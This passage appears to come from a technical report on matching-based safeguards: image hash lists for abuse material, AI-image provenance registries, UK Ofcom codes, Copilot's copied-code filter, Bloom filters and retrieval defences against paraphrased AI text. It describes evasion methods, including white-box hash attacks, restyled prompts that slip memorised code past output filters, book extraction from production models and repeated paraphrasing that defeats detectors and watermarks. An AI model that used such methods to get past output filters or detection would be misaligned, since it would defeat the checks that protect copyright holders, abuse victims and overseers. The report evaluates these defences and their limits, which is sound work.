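The vote requires noisy copies of the reference picture, so the catalog must contain either the picture itself or many hashes made from it. Shared lists such as StopNCII's usually contain neither.

Abuse images already in circulation can't be hardened, because nobody controlled them before they spread, and changing the copy behind a catalog entry doesn't change the copies people already have. That leaves only the vote, which is much weaker on its own. Excluding the two CertPHash versions again, the vote alone reduced white-box attack success from 100% to 58% and black-box success from 27% to 24%.

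A company that runs an image model controls its outputs until it hands them over, so it could harden each one and keep the result as a reference. It can withhold any image it recognises as abusive, but it would have to harden all the others because it can't tell which ones somebody will later misuse. Hardening each image would take thousands of passes through the hash network, and with most of the hashes tested, every customer would receive a visibly altered image.

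## AI-generated abuse images and what a list cannot contain

A hash list covers only abuse images that someone has found and an analyst has confirmed as illegal. Platforms then check uploads against the list. An image that a model has just generated has been neither found nor confirmed, so the list contains nothing for it to match, however well the hash function resists compression, cropping or attack.

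### A new picture matches only by accident

PDQ treats a new abuse image like any other picture unrelated to those on the list, so it flags new abuse images at roughly the same rate as innocent pictures. At Meta's recommended threshold, that rate is close to zero. A threshold loose enough to flag 36% of innocent uploads would also flag about 36% of new abuse images, which is no better than picking uploads at random.

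The two rates could differ somewhat if abuse images tend to share poses and framing. Celebrity portraits suggest how large this effect might be. At PhotoDNA's looser threshold, about 1 in 62 new portraits would match a list of ten million others, so even a list of similar pictures would miss more than 98% of new ones.

The lists also lack new photographs of abuse, but Farid's plan could rely on people trading the same pictures for years. Someone with an image model needs old pictures less. Two outputs from the same prompt usually differ in layout, so listing one does little to catch the next, and a collection of private outputs may contain no listed image.

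### What a list still catches

Once a generated image is on a list, a matcher can detect copies of it as well as it detects copies of a listed photograph. NCMEC offers companies a list of generated CSAM alongside its list of known CSAM, according to *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's guide for developers building on its models. How much such a list helps depends on how often people share existing generated images instead of making new ones.

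A list can also catch a known image that someone has altered slightly with a model. A change of tint leaves the broad pattern of light and dark in place, so the hash should stay close to the original's. Replacing a large part of the picture is more likely to prevent a match. In the Australian police test, PDQ missed just over half of the copies that had a large opaque logo, and a model that redraws the whole scene may leave even less of the original pattern to match. The published tests used compression, crops and logos, so any catch rate for edits by an image model is a guess.

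Matching is most likely to work on known images that users upload, because the check is the same one social networks run. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some people upload CSAM to ChatGPT and ask the model to describe it. Hash matching and a classifier let OpenAI detect these uploads and stop the model from complying. Blocking a listed image also prevents any output the model would have made from it, which would not have been on any list.

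### The Internet Watch Foundation's count

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline that vets images for listing, counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. It counted 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 in 2024.

These numbers show that there is a lot of this material and that video, once rare, now makes up a large share of what analysts find. They don't measure how well hash matching works, because the IWF counts items that its analysts have found and assessed. Calculating a miss rate would require knowing how many such items went through a matcher and how many it flagged. The count also leaves out anything nobody has found, and it can rise partly because analysts look harder or in new places.

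Analysts have now seen every item in the count, so the IWF can hash them all. Eight thousand new entries would be a small addition to the existing catalogs. The difficulty is how long it takes for an analyst to see a picture, which the annual total doesn't measure.

The growth in video poses a more practical problem, because a service needs a separate matcher for videos, and adding a title screen is often enough to defeat Facebook's.

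### What AI companies check

OpenAI uses hash matching to compare images with those its child safety team has flagged and with a vetted library from Thorn, an organisation that builds tools for detecting CSAM. It also runs Thorn's classifier on uploads to find CSAM that nobody has listed. For text, OpenAI says it checks prompts, runs classifiers that take context into account, and has people review what the classifiers flag. The company reports uploads of CSAM and requests for it to NCMEC, and bans the accounts.

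A request for abuse material can therefore lead to a report even if the model never produces a picture. A social network normally sees only the finished image, but the provider of a hosted model has the prompt, the upload and the output, and a user has to get past the checks on all three.

The developer guide recommends a similar combination. Developers can get PhotoDNA through the Tech Coalition, an industry body, use PDQ, or buy Thorn's product. For video, they can use a matcher from YouTube. They also need a hash list, and some suppliers provide only the list or only the software. The IWF offers a combined service for small companies. According to OpenAI, hash matching finds known material "even after someone resizes, compresses, or otherwise modifies a file". Outside tests support this for resizing and compression, but "otherwise modifies" is too broad, since a modest crop defeats PDQ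 and often PhotoDNA.

The guide also warns that OpenAI's free moderation tool cannot replace dedicated CSAM detection. The tool's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, so a developer who adds image uploads to an app and relies on the tool would have no check for abuse images.

Google's Content Safety API gives other companies a classifier that assigns each picture or video a priority for human review. Ranking makes sense because new abuse images are so rare among uploads that even an accurate classifier could raise mostly false flags, so reviewers would want to start with the files most likely to be abuse. Google, Meta and Anthropic also say they scan their training data for known CSAM.

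None of these descriptions gives the share of abuse images that the checks catch, partly for legal reasons. Possessing or creating CSAM is a crime in the United States, and OpenAI says this makes it illegal to test a model by trying to make it produce such material, even simulated material. The company supports a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which it says would give clear legal protection to responsible detection and reporting work.

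The ban affects classifiers much more than hash matching. A hash function does not depend on what a picture shows, so researchers can fill a catalog with harmless photographs, alter copies of them and count the matches. They have done this for every hash covered so far. They can also run a classifier on innocent pictures and count the false flags. But they need abuse images to measure how many a classifier misses, and for new generated material they would have to create the test set. Outsiders are therefore least able to check the miss rate of classifiers, which companies rely on to detect unlisted pictures.

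### Registering everything a model makes

A company could record the hash of every picture its model produces instead of waiting for somebody to find a harmful one. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared registry of these hashes, based on the paper's own hash function, DINOHash. A match would show which company's model made a picture, but not whether the picture is harmful, because the registry would include harmless pictures too. Investigators who already had an abusive image could use a match to identify the company and ask it about the account used to generate the image.

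DINOHash starts from DINOv2, a neural network that Meta trained to give similar outputs for cropped, blurred or recoloured versions of a picture. The network outputs 768 numbers for each picture. DINOHash combines these into 96 numbers that are uncorrelated on the training pictures, then writes a 1 for each positive number and a 0 for each negative one.

The researchers tested it on a million pictures from DiffusionDB, a public collection of outputs from the image model Stable Diffusion, making this one of the few hash tests on model outputs. To imitate a screenshot that someone had edited, they cropped 20% from each side, leaving 36% of the picture, and compressed the rest heavily. Then they changed the brightness or contrast, or blurred or smoothed the picture. For the matching test, they also erased a square and laid random text over the result.

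DINOHash kept more of its bits under this treatment than NeuralHash did, and it also outperformed Stable Signature, a watermark that Meta builds into the image model. The paper reports an average gain of 12% over earlier hashes and watermarks. A crop of this size is far beyond what PhotoDNA or PDQ tolerates, so the improvement is considerable for ordinary edits. Singhi and colleagues wrote that their training makes deliberate evasion extremely difficult, even for someone with full access to the network, but Sun and colleagues later evaded DINOHash in every white-box attempt, using fairly large changes to the images.

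#### False matches in a very large registry

The paper calculates the false-match rate instead of measuring it, because the researchers considered the rate too small to measure. If each of the 96 bits is an independent coin toss, the chance that two unrelated pictures agree on at least τ bits is

P = Σ C(96, i) / 2⁹⁶, summed from i = τ to 96.

If a match requires 80 of the 96 bits to agree, P is about 1 in 96 billion, but a registry needs an entry for every picture the company's model has ever made. With a billion entries, about one unrelated picture in 96 would match something, and with ten billion, about one in ten. A stricter threshold would reduce these false matches but miss more edited copies.

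The coin-toss assumption is also optimistic. Numbers that are uncorrelated across one set of pictures are not necessarily independent, and they may be correlated on a narrower set, such as portraits. On celebrity faces, NeuralHash's 96 bits were equivalent to only about 31 independent bits.

A company can put the same watermark in every picture its models generate, so the checker needs only one entry per company and the list doesn't grow with each new picture. But someone can damage or copy a watermark, whereas a hash adds nothing to the picture that anyone could remove.

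#### Keeping the registry private

A list of everything people have generated is sensitive because a leaked hash might help someone reconstruct part of a user's prompt. The proposed system therefore encrypts the hashes and compares them without decrypting them. Several parties hold pieces of the key and have to cooperate to read even the result of a search. This takes a lot of extra computing, and Singhi and colleagues acknowledge that it could make the system too slow for real-time use.

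They argue that encryption also makes spoofing impossible, because an attacker can't see which hashes are in the registry. That seems too strong, since anyone who uses a participating generator has pictures that are in the registry and could compute their hashes with a copy of DINOHash. A successful forgery could make a real photograph appear AI-generated, which might lead people to dismiss genuine evidence of abuse.

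#### Pictures from everywhere else

The registry contains no outputs from models whose operators don't take part. Someone who sets out to make abuse images has good reason to use such a model, such as an openly available one on a private computer, where no company checks prompts or reports accounts. The companies most likely to register their outputs already filter them, so the registry would be least effective against its most important targets, the people who deliberately make abuse images.

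Singhi and colleagues expected gaps of this kind. When a picture has no match in the registry, their system falls back on a detector that checks whether it looks AI-made. They tested the detector on cropped and compressed pictures, half from four commercial generators and half real photographs, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Generator | Correct answers, best version on average |
|---|---|
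| DALL-E 3 | 98.0% |
| Midjourney v5 | 80.4% |
| Adobe Firefly | 75.4% |
| DALL-E 2 | 58.4% |

The average of 78% was well above the 62% of the best earlier detector. But the results depended heavily on the generator, and the researchers had trained the detector on pictures from only one model, Stable Diffusion XL. All four generators in the test are several years old, so the results are weak evidence of how well the detector would work on pictures from current ones. The detector also cannot tell an abusive picture from a harmless one, so it could only supplement a classifier that can.

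### Ofcom's rules of 2026

Ofcom's codes of practice under the Online Safety Act, which recommend ways for services to meet their legal duties, now include both hash matching and the detection of unlisted material. The first new measure concerns intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 18 May recommends that services check uploads against a hash list at least as good as StopNCII's.

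Platforms had until 30 September to put measures in place, according to SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse*. SWGfL, the charity that runs StopNCII, adds that platforms that don't use hash matching must be able to justify the system they use. Ofcom (2026) warned companies about the approaching deadline three weeks beforehand.

The second package went before Parliament on 16 November. *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (DCMS, 2026), from the government department responsible for online safety, lists amendments to four existing codes and a new code on "unknown content". Parliament has 40 days to object, according to a written statement by the minister, Ian Murray (*Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). If it does not, Ofcom can issue the codes, and they take effect 21 days later. *UK leaves client-side scanning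 out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) gives February 2027 as the expected date.

| Measure | Services covered | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching for intimate images | High-risk services that are pornography sites, have more than 700,000 monthly UK users, or store and share files; large services at medium or high risk; large general search engines | 30 September 2026 |
| Wider hash matching for known CSAM | Now includes pornography sites that host users' uploads | Expected February 2027 |
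| Detection of previously unseen CSAM images | Large platforms, for publicly shared content only | Expected February 2027 |

The November package also recommends hash matching for terrorist material and permanent bans for adults who share CSAM. Ofcom had recommended hash matching for known CSAM since December 2024, so the larger change is the duty to look for images that are not on any list.

Ofcom says the intimate-image measure applies to services where users can generate pictures as well as upload or share them, which could include some AI image services. But the Online Safety Act of 2023 defined a user-to-user service as one where people can encounter what other users have generated, uploaded or shared. A generator that shows each picture only to the person who asked for it would not meet that definition.

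The measure also does little about new deepfakes of adults. Ofcom cites generative AI as one reason intimate image abuse is increasing, but hash matching stops a deepfake only after someone has submitted it to a list. The duty to look for previously unseen images covers only CSAM. For new deepfakes of adults, the UK relies on a ban on "nudification" tools and a requirement to take images down within 48 hours, both of which Ofcom mentions as companion laws.

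### Arguments for the rules

A hash list protects people only on the services that use it. If a pornography site does not check its uploads, an image that every large social network blocks can still spread there, though the site could check for it with existing technology. In DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), Hannah Swirsky of the IWF calls hash matching "tried and trusted" and describes wider use as a lifeline for victims, who would know that more platforms can stop the sharing of their abuse. The IWF supplies hash lists and so has an interest in their wider use, but the PhotoDNA and PDQ tests support her claim for unaltered and compressed copies.

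The duty to find unseen material could also make the lists more useful. When a classifier on a large platform flags a new picture and a reviewer confirms it, the platform can share the hash, and a small service without a classifier can use it to block later copies. This gets generated images onto the lists sooner, but it doesn't help with pictures that nobody posts publicly.

### Accuracy and privacy

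When Ofcom's proposals first appeared, the lawyer Graham Smith objected in *Ofcom’s proactive technology measures* (2025) that the most ambitious of them described how large platforms should evaluate detection tools but set no concrete limits on their performance. Automated blocking restricts freedom of expression, and European human rights law requires such restrictions to be clear and certain. Smith also contrasted the British approach with EU law, which forbids governments from imposing general monitoring on platforms.

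Ofcom has partly met this objection by narrowing its plans. Martin reports that it dropped automatic fraud detection from its original proposals because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for CSAM images. It intends to consult on other harms in spring 2027. Confidence in a tool is still different from a published error rate, and a wrong decision will now do more harm because the penalty for sharing CSAM is a permanent ban. The rules make exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report unwanted images.

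The government counts it as an advantage that a platform can remove a hash match "without anyone having to see it first". This is reasonable as a first step when the catalog entry has been vetted and the match threshold is tight, since the platform can restore a wrongly removed picture. But an unreviewed match is a poor basis for a ban, because PhotoDNA's real error rate is uncertain and the software could not distinguish a forged match from a true one. This reasoning does not extend to pictures flagged by a classifier, because no human has ever judged them.

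The limit to publicly shared content avoids the hardest privacy conflict. Ofcom said it has no power under the Act to regulate devices, so the codes don't require the kind of phone scanning that Apple planned. For encrypted chats, the codes let a platform judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that a British police report supports. Ofcom acknowledged that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy", and it could affect members who had shared nothing illegal. TechRadar's *Ofcom wants to double down on file monitoring in 2026* earlier reported experts' concern about the precedent of extending CSAM detection to file-sharing and other services.

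Under section 121 of the Act, however, Ofcom can order a company to use accredited software to find CSAM, including in private messages. The government's accuracy standards for such software came into force in September 2026, but by mid-November Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool, according to Martin. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom's advice on those standards favoured accreditation by audit and rejected mandatory independent testing. An audit can check a developer's records and methods, but PhotoDNA's error rate of "1 in 50 billion" has long circulated in official documents without anyone pointing to the test behind it.

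## GitHub Copilot's filter for copied text and code

Image matchers need perceptual hashes because a picture can change in every pixel and still look the same. Text allows a simpler check for whether two passages share a run of characters. GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, applies this check to the outputs of Copilot, its AI coding assistant. Copilot's model was trained on public code and sometimes repeats it, so a developer can end up with someone else's code without knowing its licence. In June 2022 GitHub let users block suggestions that match public code for 150 characters or more, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022).

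The catalog here is public code, nearly all of it harmless. But a filter could use a list of harmful passages in the same way, and researchers can test copied code and text openly.

### Cutting text into overlapping sequences

A cryptographic hash of a whole output would not find a copied paragraph inside it, because the new text around the paragraph changes the hash. Text matchers therefore cut each stored document into short overlapping sequences, called n-grams, and hash each one separately. The n is the sequence's length in characters, words or tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes). The matcher cuts a new output the same way and looks up every sequence.

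Suppose the stored text is "keeper counted every ship before the fog" and n is four words. The text yields four sequences, and all of them contain the word "ship".

| Stored sequence | After "ship" becomes "boat" |
|---|---|
| keeper counted every ship | keeper counted every boat |
| counted every ship before | counted every boat before |
| every ship before the | every boat before the |
| ship before the fog | boat before the fog |

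The altered passage keeps six of its seven words but no longer contains any stored sequence. In a longer passage, changing one word affects only the n sequences that contain it, so the matcher still finds the others. The matcher misses a copy completely if the copy shares no unbroken run of n words with the original. With ten-word sequences, changing every tenth word is enough.

With a smaller n, the filter misses fewer such copies but also flags stock phrases that people write independently. Choosing n therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing the match threshold for images.

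### "Seen before?" in little memory

Storing the billions of sequences in a large text collection as text would take too much memory. A Bloom filter instead stores only a long row of bits, which all start at 0. To add a sequence, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a sequence, it computes the positions again and checks whether all those bits are 1.

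A small filter might have ten bits, all starting at 0, and two hash functions. One stored sequence sets bits 2 and 7, and another sets bits 4 and 9. If a new sequence hashes to positions 3 and 7, bit 3 is still 0, so the sequence isn't stored. If it hashes to positions 2 and 9, both bits are 1, and the filter reports a match even though two different sequences set them. Adding sequences never turns a 1 back into a 0, so the filter always recognises a stored sequence. Its only possible error is to block a sequence that isn't stored.

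For N sequences and a false-match rate f, the filter needs

m = −N · ln f / (ln 2)²

bits, and the best number of hash functions is (m/N) · ln 2. A rate of 1% takes about 9.6 bits per sequence and seven hash functions, whatever the length of the sequences. Ten English words stored as text take around 480 bits.

That 1% applies to each lookup. An output of 50 tokens needs about 50 lookups, so if the errors are independent, an entirely new output has a 39% chance of at least one false match. A service that rejected the whole output after any match would need a much lower rate. Reducing this to one false rejection in 1,000 outputs would take about 23 bits per sequence, which is still little storage.

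### A perfect filter that let near-copies through

GitHub has not published how its filter works, so Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a stricter one, called MemFree, in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (2022). Each time the model chooses a token, MemFree looks up the ten-token sequence that the token would complete. If the sequence is in the Bloom filter, the model must use its next most likely token instead.

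The researchers built the filter from the Pile, a public text collection of about 800 gigabytes. They stored only sequences that occur at least ten times, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. The filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, but would have taken up 40.5 if it had included every sequence.

The main tests used GPT-Neo models in four sizes, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. These models are openly available and were trained on the Pile. The researchers gave a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and compared its next 50 with the original. Without MemFree, the largest model reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly. With MemFree, it reproduced four, all from text that occurred fewer than ten times and so was missing from the filter.

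They measured near-copies with BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts how many one- to four-word sequences two texts share. They counted any score above 0.75 out of 1 as a near-copy, a cut-off they chose by reading examples. Even before filtering, they found up to twice as many memorised passages when they included near-copies.

With MemFree on, the average BLEU score stayed at about 0.6 for every model size. The filter therefore reduced near-copying as well as exact copying, but many outputs were still similar to the originals. In the clearest failures, the model changed about one token in ten and otherwise reproduced the memorised text. Many, but not all, of these were lists of numbers.

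Most outputs needed fewer than five changed tokens to pass the filter. This figure overstates how easily close copies pass, because it includes outputs that were never close copies. An exact copy of 50 tokens needs at least five changes before it has no run of ten matching tokens.

The researchers also tested Copilot itself with blocking turned on. They tried to get memorised code past the filter using only the black-box access of ordinary users. When they wrote their prompts in a different style, Copilot reproduced well-known code in that style, and the filter did not stop it. In other cases, small errors in Copilot's output broke the match without any attempt at evasion. The paper gives examples from Copilot but no success rate.

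The paper gives near-copying rates for GPT-3, which had no such filter. The newer of two versions produced near-copies of 30 of 42 open-source licences when prompted with the original wording, and of 25 when prompted with restyled text. For the openings of novels, the numbers were 7 and 5 out of 77. Restyling evades an exact-match filter because a capable model can reproduce a text from memory while changing its form, and the filter stores only one form.

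#### What MemFree would block by mistake

Ippolito and colleagues also checked how often correct, human-written answers to standard language tasks contained a sequence in the filter. Among summaries of US bills, 88.6% did. Many of the matches were true matches with stored text, such as the full title of an Act of Congress, which there is good reason to repeat in a summary.

In English and Russian versions of one task, the filter matched 4.7% of the English sequences and 42.9% of the Russian ones. GPT-Neo's vocabulary is based on English, so the model splits Russian words into many tokens, and a ten-token sequence may cover only a word or two. A service that works in several languages would need to set the sequence length n separately for each.

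### Near-copies in newer models

Newer studies confirm that exact matching undercounts what models memorise, but their estimates of how much differ. In Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), approximate copying was roughly 24 times as common as exact copying on average. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found a much smaller gap for OLMo 2 32B, an open model. They counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it when given the preceding text. On Wikipedia articles, 1.42% of passages were extractable word for word, and 2.57% when near-copies were included.

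An exact comparison of whole passages would therefore have missed about 45% of the extractable ones. For some passages, the chance of an exact copy was zero but the chance of a near-copy was above 85%.

A filter that looks for shorter sequences would catch some of these near-copies. If a 50-token passage differs from the original in four tokens, at least ten tokens in a row still match, so MemFree would flag it. A filter that requires 150 matching characters could miss the same passage after a single change, because 50 tokens of English is a little over 200 characters and a change in the middle leaves just over 100 on either side.

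Those figures describe models without an output filter. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 and obtained long, nearly exact passages of books from all of them, despite the services' safeguards. Most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, but one model returned four books almost in full. The study does not give a miss rate for the output filters alone. Copied passages that long probably contain long exact runs, so the filters may not have covered those books.

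### What Copilot and Microsoft check today

Copilot's filter is still optional. According to GitHub's current documentation, if a user chooses to block matches, Copilot compares each suggestion and the code around it (about 150 characters) with public code on GitHub and hides any "match, or a near match". The documentation does not define a near match. GitHub's description of the filter already mentioned near matches in 2022, when Ippolito and colleagues got altered copies through, so the phrase doesn't show that the filter has improved since then.

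The catalog covers all public repositories on GitHub, but it leaves out private code and code hosted elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. Users who allow matches can see where the code came from and its licence, a feature that GitHub (2023) introduced as a private beta. Copilot does not check suggestions that the user has edited.

Copilot's coding agent, which carries out whole programming tasks in the background, keeps matching code and highlights it in a log even when the setting is on "Block", according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). Developers who rely on the setting may not realise this, and they are less likely to read an agent's code line by line than a short suggestion.

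Microsoft sells a similar check, called protected-material detection, to companies that build on language models. Its limits depend on the kind of text:

| Material | What the documentation says it flags |
|---|---|
| Song lyrics | More than 11 words |
| News articles | More than 200 characters, copied or "substantially similar" |
| Selected web content (pages on webmd.com) | More than 200 characters, copied or "substantially similar" |
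| Recipes | 40 characters or more of anecdote or creative description, but not ingredients or basic instructions |
| Code | Matches with known GitHub repositories |

Microsoft promises to catch some near-copies, but its documentation gives no error rates. One example in the documentation describes a customer screening for book excerpts, though none of the text categories covers books. The code index stops at 6 April 2023, so the check misses more than three and a half years of newer code.

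### The case for a simple filter

Exact matching takes little compute. MemFree made 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds on one processor core, and one output needs only a few dozen. An operator can also calculate the false-match rate in advance and knows that no stored sequence will get through. None of the image matchers offers a comparable guarantee with so little compute.

That may be enough for accidental copying, since most people who use Copilot want working code and have no reason to disguise a copy. In an early study by GitHub (2021), an automatic search found no significant overlap with the training code for most suggestions and picked out 473 cases for a closer look. GitHub now says that matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. GitHub's own matcher produced that rate, so it excludes any near-copies the matcher misses.

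A filter that needs little compute can also trigger a step that needs more. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, used a Bloom filter to find copied passages in a model's output, then had a second model rewrite them. They had trained the first model on news articles, and about 20% of its outputs contained a quotation of more than 100 characters. Rewriting reduced this to 0.1% or less. The system could guarantee that no long quotation got through if it also refused to answer whenever one remained. Some of the remaining quotations were names that should not be changed, such as a church's 62-character name.

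Copyright disputes over Copilot also concern output that isn't an exact copy. In the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), programmers alleged that Copilot had reproduced their code without attribution. The court accepted that they faced a plausible risk of injury, but rejected their claim that Copilot had illegally removed copyright information, because the tool creates new works that never contained that information.

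### Harmful text in other words

This kind of filter suits copyright because copyright protects how an author expresses something, and generally not the facts. With dangerous instructions, the harm comes from the facts, which a reader can use in any wording.

The rewriting system's answers to questions about the news articles were almost as accurate after rewriting as before, scoring 47.8% on one set compared with 47.9%. This is a success for copyright, because the wording changes and the information remains. If the same system were applied to a dangerous manual, the text would no longer match the original but would still contain the instructions.

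Programs can also keep their function when their text changes. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite six open-source projects from scratch, producing 54 rewrites. They used JPlag to compare the rewrites with the originals. JPlag is a plagiarism detector that ignores changes to names and layout, so it tolerates more changes than an exact-match filter. Forty-two rewrites scored below 25% similarity, and 34 of those still passed tests that checked whether they behaved like the original. The tests ran only part of each program, so they may have missed some differences. If a model rewrote known malware as thoroughly, a list of the original's code sequences would probably be of little use for detecting the new version.

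A list of exact sequences could still catch unchanged copies of a known manual or manifesto, whether a user uploads one or a model has memorised it. It would also flag a news report that quotes the same passage. Sharing the list could expose the harmful text itself. *Data Portraits (2023)*, which describes Bloom filters for recording training data, warns that if a filter holds every overlapping sequence, someone with a fragment of the text could recover the rest by guessing. Storing only sequences that don't overlap makes this harder, but a copied run must then be almost twice as long as a stored sequence before it is certain to contain a complete one.

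Catching a paraphrase requires a matcher that compares meaning, usually through embeddings. Unlike a Bloom filter, such a matcher is not guaranteed to recognise every stored item.

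## Searching a store of a model's past outputs for paraphrases

A reworded passage can get past a filter that looks for exact runs of text, but it usually keeps many of the original's distinctive words. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, measured how often a search can still find the original. They stored the outputs of several language models, had another model paraphrase them, and searched the store using each paraphrase.

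The search method was designed to recognise AI-written text, such as a student's essay, whether or not it was harmful. A catalog of harmful texts would be searched in the same way, so the share of paraphrases the method found is useful evidence of what such a catalog could catch. Its false-match rate is less useful evidence because it was measured on ordinary human writing, while a search for dangerous instructions would also have to let through safety manuals and textbooks on the same subject.

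### Finding the closest entry

In this system, the company that runs the model saves every output. When someone such as a teacher submits a suspicious passage, the software finds the most similar stored output. If the similarity is above a threshold, the software reports that the model wrote the passage.

The researchers tried two ways of measuring similarity. The first uses P-SP, a network trained on paraphrases, to turn each text into an embedding. The score for a passage y′ is its highest cosine similarity with any stored output yᵢ:

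score = max cos(f(y′), f(yᵢ)), taken over all i.

The second uses BM25, a standard search-engine formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 scores have no fixed scale, so the researchers used them only to pick the closest entry. They then scored that entry by word overlap:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the passage + words in the entry).

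Suppose the store contains "the keeper counted every ship before the fog", and someone rewrites it as "before the fog came, the keeper had counted each ship". The texts have 8 and 10 words and share 7, so the overlap, counting the shared words in both texts, is 14/18, or 0.78. Their longest common run is only three words, so a filter that looks for shared four-word sequences would find none.

### One round of paraphrasing

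For the attack, the researchers built DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with 11 billion parameters. They trained it on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same novels, which paraphrase each other because they describe the same events in different words. Users can set how much DIPPER changes the wording and how much it reorders the content. At the heaviest setting in the main tests, it changed roughly 60% of the words and reordered the text.

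The attacker tried to evade detection without access to the store or the detector, and had only one attempt per text. The texts were model answers to general questions, each about 300 tokens long. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human answers to the same questions.

| Detector | GPT-2 XL, original | GPT-2 XL, heaviest paraphrase | GPT-3.5, heaviest paraphrase |
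|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 55.8% | not tested |
| DetectGPT | 74.9% | 7.6% | 0% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 59.2% | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| Store search, embedding | 100% | 87.7% | 85.1% |
| Store search, shared words | 100% | 97.8% | 96.2% |

The first three detectors look for traces of AI in the wording. A watermark makes the model choose certain words more often, DetectGPT checks whether the wording is unusually probable under a language model, and the classifier was trained on examples of human and AI text. Paraphrasing disturbs these traces, but it changes names, dates and technical terms much less, so a search can use them to find the original.

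The word search did better than the embedding search, even though it is simpler and embeddings are meant to be good at paraphrases. The gap widened when the store held answers to the same questions from three models. On paraphrases of GPT-2 XL's answers, the embedding search's detection rate fell to 75.4%, while the word search still found 95.2%. With more answers to each question in the store, a human answer was probably more likely to resemble one of them, so the threshold had to rise. The embedding search used P-SP, a simple network that averages word embeddings, and newer networks may do better.

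Some of the other detectors have improved since 2023. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a newer statistical detector called Fast-DetectGPT scored the AI text higher in about 95% of random pairs of AI and human text, whether or not the AI text had been paraphrased. This figure doesn't measure how many AI texts the detector would catch at a 1% false-match rate. But Shportko and Verbitsky (2026), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, found that the most accurate combinations of detectors also lost the most accuracy under paraphrasing.

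OpenAI's current text watermark is detected in about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-match rate of 1%, but in only 17% after a quarter of the words have changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). The store search withstood heavier rewriting, though it was tested on different and somewhat longer texts.

### Larger stores and shorter passages

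The store in the main test held 3,000 outputs. Krishna and colleagues also tested stores of up to 15 million outputs from a model trained to continue either old books or Wikipedia articles, searching for 2,000 paraphrases. As the store grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, the word search's detection rate fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for the book-like text and from 90.0% to 80.4% for the Wikipedia-like text.

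Keeping false matches at 1% in a larger store requires a stricter threshold, which misses some paraphrases. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT received about 2 billion visits a month in 2023, so storing one output per visit for a month would make a store 133 times larger than their largest. If the detection rate kept falling by the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in store size, it would be about 95% for the book-like text and 63% for the Wikipedia-like text after that month. These figures extrapolate far beyond a small range of store sizes, but they suggest that subject matter could make a large difference.

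Short passages are much harder to find. In a store of 2 million outputs, the word search found fewer than 25% of paraphrases using only their first 20 tokens. The rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens. A short harmful message could therefore be hard to match even if a long document on the same subject was easy to find.

Krishna and colleagues think even a 1% false-match rate is probably too high in practice. It would clearly be too high for screening harmful text, because a service that checked a million texts a day would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. A catalog of only confirmed harmful texts should allow a lower rate, because it would be much smaller than a store of everything a model has written, but the study did not test such a catalog.

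### Five rounds of paraphrasing

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues replied in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) by running DIPPER repeatedly, each time on the previous round's output. This attack also requires no access to the store. They first tested it on 100 news passages, which they stored as if a model had written them. The search found every passage after one round of paraphrasing, but only 25% after five.

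*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a survey of the field by Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), cites this drop of about 75%. A revised version of the reply used 1,000 AI passages and 1,000 human ones, and the search still found just under 60% of the AI passages after five rounds, a much smaller but still serious loss.

Krishna and colleagues had warned that repeated paraphrasing would change the meaning too much. The survey does not settle whether the matcher missed the same content in new words or was right not to match text whose meaning had changed.

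Sadasivan and colleagues asked people to compare paraphrases with their originals. After one round of paraphrasing, people judged in 70% of ratings that the paraphrase kept all or most of the information, and in none that it shared only the topic. After five rounds, they judged that it kept all or most of the information in 61% of ratings, and that it shared only the topic in 17.5%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 57 ratings per round, so the true share for the 17.5% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 29%. When Llama 2 did the paraphrasing, people judged in 80% of ratings that all or most of the information remained after five rounds.

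In one of their examples, the original text described an operation to remove a boy's appendix, but in the paraphrase surgeons removed "a large primary cancer and five smaller growths". The boy's situation, the hospital and the prayer campaign were still recognisable, so a search might well match the two texts even though the central fact had changed.

### What the ratings do to the score

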